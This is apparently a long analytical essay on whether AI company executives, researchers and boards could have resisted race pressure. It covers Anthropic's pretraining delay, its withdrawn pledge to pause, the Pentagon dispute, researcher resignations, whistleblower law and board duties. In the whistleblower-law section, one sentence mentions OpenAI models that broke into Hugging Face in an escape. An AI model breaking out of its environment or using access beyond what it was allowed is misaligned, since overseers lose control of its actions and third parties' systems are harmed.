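On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei said it was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model.

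Anthropic took other steps at about the same time. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, which delayed some launches (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

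The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei would like the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days of every company, which is more than four times the wait he has chosen for his own. That isn't dishonest, because a rule puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals must follow it too. But he calls the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer, which suggests that competition did not determine the number.

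Whether six weeks is a long delay depends on the comparison. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that pace, a company that stopped work for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it had the year before. The delay is therefore small relative to the danger. Amodei instead compares it with the few months that separate the leading American companies. If that gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it.

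Critics doubt that Anthropic gave up anything. The announcement came 11 days after its shares began trading, following an offering that raised a record $81 billion. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which seems to count against the idea that investors punish restraint. But it is hard to be sure what moved the price, because Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a major breakthrough in defeating encryption.

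People suspected Anthropic of using safety as marketing even before the delay. It reportedly filed for its share offering in June, days before it called for a coordinated pause, and outside observers connected the two, according to an analysis published by Fudan University. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. He argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI did postpone its share offering. Altman said that an offering in 2026 would be ill-advised because of concerns about AI safety, though he may have had other reasons too.

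Another suspicion is that the delay was ordinary scheduling. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent these weeks on their later training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, because Anthropic had never published an earlier start date to compare with the new one.

Other commenters replied that a false claim would be foolish. Afterimage thinks Anthropic would lose the trust it still has for a very small gain, and Jacob Young expects that an employee would expose the lie. Both points are fair, but they apply mainly to an outright lie. A company could truthfully announce a six-week delay that was convenient for it.

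The staff moves are harder to dismiss. Engineers who build models are expensive and scarce, and a company could make a normal gap between training runs look virtuous without reassigning more than 100 of them. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could also check where those people are in six months and how the company used its computing power in December.

### The pledge to pause

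Nine months before the delay, Anthropic withdrew a promise that might have required one. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which set out the safeguards more dangerous models would need. PC Gamer quotes the company as writing then that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

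The promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how it grew. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. Many people nevertheless understood the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

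Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. The policy describes a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others kept developing AI without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

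Two duties to delay remain:

- If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

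Both conditions will be hard to meet. The leading companies are so close together that clear evidence of a safe lead should be rare, and one careless competitor is enough to cancel the second duty. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), version 3.1 clarified in April that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic used that freedom in the November delay.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added practical reasons. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers.

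The last reason is weaker than it sounds, because a company that can't build the safeguards can still pause. Under the old policy, it was supposed to stop building the models that needed them. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave the reason that does bear on pausing when he told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", in remarks quoted by Futurism. He was arguing that stopping would be pointless, which is different from arguing that a person of reasonable firmness would have been unable to stop.

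Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It therefore dropped the pledge before facing the pressure that was supposed to make the pledge unworkable. Toscano, by contrast, filled in the false medical report after Leonardo had threatened him by telephone.

Williams and Freund offer a better defence of the change. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, because a company that planned to rely on the exception would be tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard and now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Their argument is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, and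 people who had believed the promise have more reason to feel cheated.

One of Anthropic's board members described the company's old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. The phrase refers to Odysseus, whose sailors tied him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. People make such commitments because they doubt that they will be firm enough when the time comes. An executive may have good reasons to drop one before the pressure arrives, such as needing the freedom to change course. But if she later gives in, she can hardly say that nobody could have resisted, even if she was honest about dropping the commitment, because its purpose was to help her resist.

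### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In the same week, Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's demand to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The department had a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human control. On 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to drop them.

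The department said it would end the contract and might declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that foreign adversaries could exploit. It also threatened to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei answered in a public statement on 26 February that Anthropic could not in good conscience agree.

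The government carried out most of what it had threatened. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement protected the same two limits, but critics disputed this.

As the deadline approached, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to get their companies to accept what Anthropic had refused by exploiting each company's fear that the others would give in. They asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing. The employees were trying to solve the prisoner's dilemma themselves by letting each side know where the other stood. OpenAI's agreement suggests that the letter came too late or had too little influence.

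Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the ban and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while that case continued. Neither order was a final ruling on whether the government had acted lawfully.

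This episode resembles duress more than any other in the industry. An identifiable party demanded a particular act, set a deadline and named the penalty, and Anthropic's leaders withstood the pressure. A duress defense would still fail under section 2.09 because the threat was to a business and not to anyone's body, but the threat was closer to unlawful pressure than anything a rival does by training a better model.

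Anthropic's leaders also refused to sign when somebody else was likely to supply what they would not. If "others will do it anyway" were always a good enough reason, they should have signed. They evidently thought some things were wrong for them to do even if a competitor did them the next day. They could reply that training a model is not wrong in that way. That may be right, but it is a claim about justification.

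The cost was serious but bearable. The contract's full value was about 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The designation was the greater danger, because it could have driven away every customer that also sold to the Pentagon. Yet revenue grew about sevenfold by the end of July. Anthropic's leaders could not have known that in February, so they deserve credit for the risk they thought they were taking.

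An explicit threat may in some ways be easier to resist than competition. The Pentagon's threat came with a deadline and a clear opponent, and refusing it won the leaders considerable public admiration. Competitive pressure mostly comes through many small decisions about schedules and budgets, and an executive who keeps a safety test at its planned length gets no such public support. This may be partly why the same leaders could defy the Pentagon in the week they withdrew a promise to pause.

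### From a short delay to a long one

If lab leaders resisted a little, that does not necessarily mean they could have resisted more. In February, according to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no AI company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. Anthropic slowed down without that help in November, so the February claim was wrong if it meant that a company could not slow down at all.

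An executive's ability to delay a model for a few weeks is weak evidence that they could delay it for much longer. Toscano refused Leonardo on the telephone before he gave in, but that does not show he could have refused forever. The harm from resisting may also rise steeply over time. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. A delay of six weeks leaves it in front, while a delay of six months puts it three months behind. After a year its customers may be leaving, and it may struggle to recruit staff or pay for computing power.

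The November delay also began when competitive pressure was unusually low. RogerDearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, notes that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much during the autumn, and that Chinese companies seemed to be falling behind. Nobody has yet seen a leading company hold back for long while all its rivals kept working as fast as they could.

The delay may also understate what Anthropic's leaders could withstand. Amodei opposes a complete stop, and if he chose six weeks because he thought that was about right, he might have been able to hold out for longer.

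The delay supports a narrower inference about the next step. If waiting six weeks did the company no serious harm, its leaders need a reason not to wait eight. The race alone is no longer enough, because it was already under way in November. They would have to point to something that changes between the sixth week and the eighth, such as a large customer that will leave or a rival's model that is about to be released. They may well be able to, but outsiders could check a reason that specific, whereas they usually can't check a general claim of competitive pressure.

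Anthropic's delay shows that it could hold back a model, even if it did so partly to improve its image, as critics suspect. If the delay did the company little harm, it is weaker evidence of its leaders' courage, but it also suggests that they were under less pressure not to delay than they had said. A delay that did serious harm would be better evidence of firmness, and would make it harder to explain why they had not shown it earlier.

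Their record is uneven. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes compelled by circumstances in ways that are hard to see from outside. About a week after Amodei's September call for the industry to slow down, Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra's success, according to The Straits Times. It released Claude Opus 5.5 that month. One person familiar with the discussions said that Anthropic was still evaluating the next model's safety as it considered a release, so the report doesn't prove that the company neglected safety. It does suggest that a rival's success could affect the timing of a release, even in the month of Amodei's call.

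January will be a better test than November was. Amodei has said the delay will continue if the security and alignment work is not good enough by then. If it isn't, and a competitor has just released something impressive, Anthropic's leaders will have to decide whether to wait again, this time with shareholders who have been told when the wait should end.

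## Researchers: resigning and going public

Unlike an executive, a researcher who thinks her company is moving too fast can't delay the next model. She controls only her own work, what she says and whether she stays.

A researcher can refuse a particular task, or move to a team that works on safety. She gives up fairly little by doing either if the company is short of safety researchers, and it takes one skilled person off building models. But the company can usually give the task to someone else. She may lose some goodwill or a promotion if she objects internally. Her objection can change a decision before any harm is done, although managers who disagree can carry on.

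A researcher who speaks publicly while still employed risks her job, but outsiders hear from someone with current knowledge. Two OpenAI researchers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July did this. Axios reported that Leo Gao compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and that Alex Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

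A researcher who resigns loses her salary and any unvested shares. If she leaves quietly, her employer loses her labour until it replaces her, and nobody outside learns why she left. A public warning can reach many people, but AI companies may not hire her again, and she may face a legal dispute over agreements she signed. Of these steps, only reporting to a regulator can lead directly to an inspection or an order, but a regulator must have power over the danger that worries her.

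A resignation letter can become a public warning by accident. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, posted his farewell letter in February 2026. It said the world was "in peril" and spread widely, although Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called it "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma, writing as mrinank in *Why I Left Anthropic*, explained that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected invitations from podcasts and news programmes. Since he had not set out to warn the public, it is hardly a failing that his letter gave them little to act on.

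### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Revkin (2026) reprints the posts in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*.

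Coxon also tried to explain why people who fear the technology keep building it. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon rejected this choice-of-evils argument. In his view, trying to solve alignment at speed would require extraordinary confidence that no better course existed, and a private company should not take that gamble for everyone. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

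He gave up some money to say this. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, and employees' shares begin to vest after six. Nobody has published what his shares would have been worth, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so even a recent recruit may have lost a good deal. He kept his shares in OpenAI. He also said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

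Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk surged over the following week, then grew further when chief executives themselves called for a slowdown.

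Congress moved more slowly than the public. Eight days after the posts, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to pass anything before the November elections was essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon's post, like other doomsday posts about AI, left people anxious and unsure what to do next.

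That is a little unfair, because Coxon did make suggestions. He wanted American companies to agree to pace themselves, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But he did not report any particular wrongdoing that an outsider could investigate. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

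The resignation had a clearer effect inside the industry. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote, "This is what we've all been saying," in an internal chat that the New York Times saw. About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google said many of their colleagues had been organising through encrypted chats and private dinners, partly to persuade executives to pause. Some who had kept their worries private now stated them under their own names.

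### Evan Hubinger agrees and stays

The most senior of them was Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. In a reply to Coxon on X, he wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted his own thread, and Nolan reports that Marks was speaking for himself and not for the company. He wrote that senior employees were more concerned than junior ones, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Lab leaders usually give the same two reasons in their defense, commercial pressure as an excuse and the irresponsible competitor as a justification.

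Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, since nobody can measure the probability of something that has never happened, but it is not eccentric. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Those questions did not set a ten-year limit, so Hubinger is more worried than the typical respondent. Other serious researchers put the risk far lower.

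The Next Web describes the position of people like Hubinger as a trap, in which everyone believes the risk is real and nobody believes they can stop alone. That may be true of the companies, but it isn't quite true of Hubinger, who could resign tomorrow and has not said that anything prevents him. He presumably stays because he thinks somebody has to work on alignment and Anthropic is a good place to do it. If so, he is relying on a justification, so his firmness isn't in question.

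Hubinger's statement also provides some evidence about what researchers risk by speaking openly. While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, he told the public that it had no plan for the central problem of his own field, and as far as anyone outside knows, he kept his job. But he is hard to replace, and a junior researcher could not be sure of the same treatment. What he said was also close to what Anthropic's chief executive says, so an employee who publicly accused the company of faking a safety test would be taking a different kind of risk.

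### Shaya Zarkesh on staying ahead

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic in about August 2026, after nearly two years there. He started in research on training models to use computers and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November, Zarkesh (2026) explains that he was no longer confident the world was better off because Anthropic existed. The letter is mainly about how the need to stay ahead had shaped his judgement.

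He believes that Anthropic's staff and leaders are sincere, and he thinks the trouble starts with that sincerity. Employees who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety to do so. Over time, he noticed that people needed a very strong case before they would make a decision that risked falling behind.

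The same reasoning gives the company a motive to think badly of its competitors. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying it does not trust others to lead, so its case weakens as its rivals look better. Zarkesh found that this motive affected his own thinking. As more people at other companies came to share Anthropic's concerns, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that work he was proud of had done harm. He writes that he did not appreciate the extent of his motivated reasoning until he had left and talked to hundreds of people outside.

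If he is right, part of the pressure that lab leaders describe comes from their own need to justify their work. Leonardo's threats would have been just as real if Toscano had thought well of him, but a rival company looks more dangerous to people who need that danger as a justification. English law lets a defendant rely on what he reasonably believed about the threat, and a belief he holds because it makes his work respectable does not meet that standard well. Coxon noticed something similar, telling Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at the company about OpenAI and China.

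People who leave have motives too. Zarkesh gave up a good job, and concluding that he should have stayed would be painful. He also spent part of the next three months among people in AI safety, whose views may have influenced him just as his colleagues' had. So his account of his own mind deserves respect, but it doesn't show whether his former colleagues are wrong.

His evidence about the company's conduct is easier to check. He says Anthropic began unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also cites the withdrawn pledge to pause. Each change may have been sensible when Anthropic made it, but all of them reduced its restraint in developing AI, as one would expect if the wish to stay ahead were influencing its decisions.

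Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for delaying its next model and letting outside evaluators in. He also worries that its distrust will make an agreement with its rivals harder to reach, because any way of pacing the industry will favour some companies over others and require them all to trust one another on the details.

### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

Researchers who left OpenAI before the summer of 2024 were less free to write such letters. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign although his shares were worth nearly $2 million. He said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

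After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from their promises. So Kokotajlo did not lose the money, but he could not have known that when he refused. His colleagues who signed may reasonably have expected the company to carry out its threat.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in the same month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. In 2024, a worried researcher at OpenAI could stay in her profession by moving to a company she thought was more careful. Coxon made the same move two years later and left again after four months.

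In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Some lawmakers have since tried to extend protection to warnings about such risks. The larger change is that researchers still working at several companies now say in public what Kokotajlo risked a fortune to be able to say after leaving.

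### What employees lose by speaking out

The best-known figures on whistleblowing come from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Of the employees whose names were known, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

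Some of those employees may have blamed whistleblowing for something that would have happened anyway, and the study could not count people whose concerns never became public cases. Even so, 82% is high enough that an employee with evidence of fraud should expect to suffer for revealing it.

Money also made a difference. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where they had no prospect of a reward. Health care companies often bill the government, and American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. The difference was probably due to this reward, which could help make up for a lost career, rather than to greater courage among health workers. AI researchers who warn about a dangerous model usually have no such reward to hope for.

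Giving a general warning about AI is probably safer than giving evidence of fraud, because the researcher accuses no one of a crime and executives often say much the same. Specific objections may be more dangerous. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denies the accusation. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and other employees will judge for themselves whether it was.

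As a result, regulators and the public hear many warnings about the end of the world but very few of the more useful kind, such as which test a company skipped and when.

### Which warnings the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken a rule. A researcher who thinks her company is lawfully building something that could kill millions of people needs a law that also protects people who report danger.

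| Law | Status | Does it cover danger where nobody has broken a law? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic |
| Most other state laws | In force | No (New York's is an exception) |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed in Congress in May 2025 | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | In force | Only partly |

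SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents when they report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not protect posts on social media. Coxon worked on pretraining and addressed the public, so the law would probably have covered neither the job nor the disclosure.

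The federal proposal, from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect an employee who reasonably believes there is a danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in existing law with the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw the escape and told the government. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending them to contractors. Congress had passed neither version by late August.

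A later Senate draft could temporarily reduce protection for employees. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would let the government block dangerous models but would also override state AI laws. It might therefore remove California's employee protections unless the final text included its own.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act. The Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who reports that her company ignored such a risk may therefore be reporting a breach, even if the same conduct would be lawful elsewhere. She would have less protection if her employer had followed every rule and she reported that the whole enterprise was too dangerous.

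These gaps affect how much blame a researcher deserves for staying silent. One factor in *Toscano* is whether the defendant had a realistic chance of getting official help. A safety researcher in California who has evidence of a catastrophic risk now has such a chance, so she needs a better reason for silence than she would have in 2024. But her colleague on a training team may have no protected way to report the same evidence outside the company.

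### Walking out only if others do

A researcher who resigns alone bears the full personal loss but slows her company very little. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on LessWrong in May 2026, suggests a conditional pledge to address this. Each signatory would promise to stop working on improving AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab made the same promise. The proposal does not specify K or N.

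Walking away could mean resigning, taking a holiday or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work but refusing to do anything except safety work. A website would verify where each signatory worked and publish running totals for each company under labels such as "Org. A". It would keep the signatories' names secret until the condition was met, then reveal them.

The pledge would make it easier for a researcher to stand firm. She would risk little by signing until enough colleagues had joined for the stoppage to matter. A company would find it much harder to dismiss several hundred researchers it needs than to dismiss one. And because rivals would lose staff at the same time, she would not be handing the lead to a less careful competitor, the fear that Coxon says keeps people at Anthropic working.

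The running totals could be useful even if nobody walked out. A researcher who believes she is the only worried person on her team might act differently if she knew there were ninety others. The Google and OpenAI employees who backed Anthropic against the Pentagon in February made a similar point when they wrote that dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

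Some risks would remain. A walkout could end in dismissal, and not everyone has the savings to go months without pay. Researchers on H-1B visas, the usual American visa for skilled workers, have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Staff at Chinese companies might face trouble from their government. The author also admits there may be no way to check a work email address without some risk of the employer finding out.

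The requirement that every lab take part may be the biggest weakness. The author's initial list has seven, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each independently had an 80% chance of reaching N signatures, the chance that all seven would do so is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. With only three labs it would be 51%. In practice the chances are not independent, since high totals at some labs would encourage researchers at others, but one company with few worried employees could still block the whole plan. Dropping the reluctant companies would make a walkout more likely, but it would also revive the objection that someone worse will take the lead.

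The plan also depends on companies needing their researchers. A commenter on the proposal suggested that progress may depend more on computing power than on people. The author replied that the labs still need their staff, but that time to have a major impact may be running out. That worry has become more pressing since OpenAI announced in September, as Axios reported, that it had built an "automated research intern".

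The author could not run the scheme and offered it to anyone who could. Many researchers say they would stop if everyone else did. If somebody set the scheme up securely, it would test that plea, because researchers could promise exactly that at little risk. Those who declined would need another explanation, such as fear of a leak or doubt that a pause would do any good.

### The case for staying

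People who leave in protest may make a company less careful. Suppose that 30 members of a team of 100 are worried about safety, and 15 of them resign. If only one in ten of their replacements is worried, the team will have 16 or 17 worried members instead of 30. The real effect could be worse, because public warnings may also discourage cautious people from applying.

This argument works best for people whose work makes AI safer. If Hubinger resigned, the world would lose some alignment research and Anthropic would lose a senior person who is willing to say that it has no plan. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon resigns, he stops doing work he considers dangerous. He can't easily say that he must keep making models more powerful so that the lab has someone careful on staff, unless his presence changes what the lab does.

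Some people have joined AI labs for similar reasons. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, where he had time to work out his views on AI. He then made a considered decision to move to Anthropic, which he describes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

Zarkesh's letter gives a reason to distrust the case for staying, even when that case is sound. A researcher who says she has to stay because her replacement would be worse is making the same argument as a company that says it has to stay in the race because its rivals are worse. Both conclusions are convenient for the people who reach them, and colleagues who have reached the same conclusion will rarely challenge it. A researcher can partly protect herself by writing down what she expects to change by staying and what would make her leave, and showing this to someone outside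 the company who will remind her of it.

### What the departures prove

The researchers who have left show that leaving is possible, but not that most people would do it. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, a Greek article published soon after Coxon's resignation, counts ten scientists who resigned with warnings, including Coxon. Anthropic alone has roughly 5,000 employees, judging by the share of them who signed "Pacing the Frontier". Others have surely left without explaining why, but on the statistical reading of the test, the great majority who stayed would still be excused.

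The number of researchers who resigned is a poor guide to what we may ask of an ordinary person, partly because many of those who stayed think they are doing the right thing. Those who left may also have been unusually brave, or have had more savings, fewer dependants or a passport that let them stay in the country.

Kokotajlo was ready to lose most of his family's wealth, and it would be harsh to blame a colleague who was not. Coxon left after four months, giving up shares he had not yet earned. That is a much smaller sacrifice to expect, at least from someone with his prospects and no visa to lose. It might be too much to expect from a researcher whose family would have to leave the country.

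Whether it is fair to expect a researcher to resign also depends on what her resignation would achieve. If the company would replace her within a month and nobody would listen to her, staying is not obviously wrong and may need no excuse. Silence is harder to defend, because a researcher who believes that her work may kill a great many people can usually tell her managers so, which is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving. If she holds a senior post at a company that tolerates public dissent, Hubinger and Marks have shown that she can probably say so publicly too.

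Executives can't easily defend themselves by pointing to the researchers who stay, because a junior employee can truthfully say that the next model would be finished without her, whereas a chief executive could delay it. The founders are also rich enough to lose a job without hardship. If a 27-year-old could give up his shares and his career over the direction of a company he did not control, the people who do control it will struggle to argue that no one could bear the personal consequences of changing direction.

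## Boards: the power to stop a company

A company's board of directors can dismiss its chief executive, who can overrule a worried researcher. Directors therefore hold the greatest formal power to stop an AI company from inside, and they can't easily say that the decision was somebody else's. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but within five days the company agreed to reinstate him and replace most of the board.

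### What directors can do

Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, puts the board in charge of the business, so a board could insist on approving every large training run and every release. In practice, boards leave most decisions to executives. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's safety policy, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Kevin Frazier, a law specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's share prospectus that such decisions go to its board.

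Directors can replace the chief executive by majority vote without proving misconduct, but they need a successor who can take over immediately and staff who will work for that person. They can also commission an outside review, which costs little and gives them facts, though they may use it to put off deciding.

A board can publish what it knows, but a lone director usually can't because she owes the company confidentiality. She can still inspect its records, have her dissent recorded in the minutes and resign. If several directors resign together, outsiders will notice, but the others keep the power to act, so if three of seven left over a dangerous model, the remaining four could approve its release the same day.

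### Whose interests directors may weigh

Directors of an ordinary company owe loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

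A board that delayed a model at great expense would therefore have a good answer to an angry shareholder. But the Delaware statute doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. It protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. That standard concerns judgement rather than courage, and it protects a board that continues as readily as one that stops. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, which excludes the people whom a dangerous model might harm.

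OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty. When the company restructured in October 2025, its agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) required them to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues and to disregard shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Not for Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, considers this requirement the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained.

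So an OpenAI director may not approve an unsafe model to spare investors a loss. She could still argue that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals to fulfill its mission, but that is the choice-of-evils argument, which does not depend on firmness. Neither company's directors can credibly say that the law forced them to put profit first.

### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business, and its six directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission. Sam Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman the president and chairman, and Ilya Sutskever the chief scientist. The other three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work for the company.

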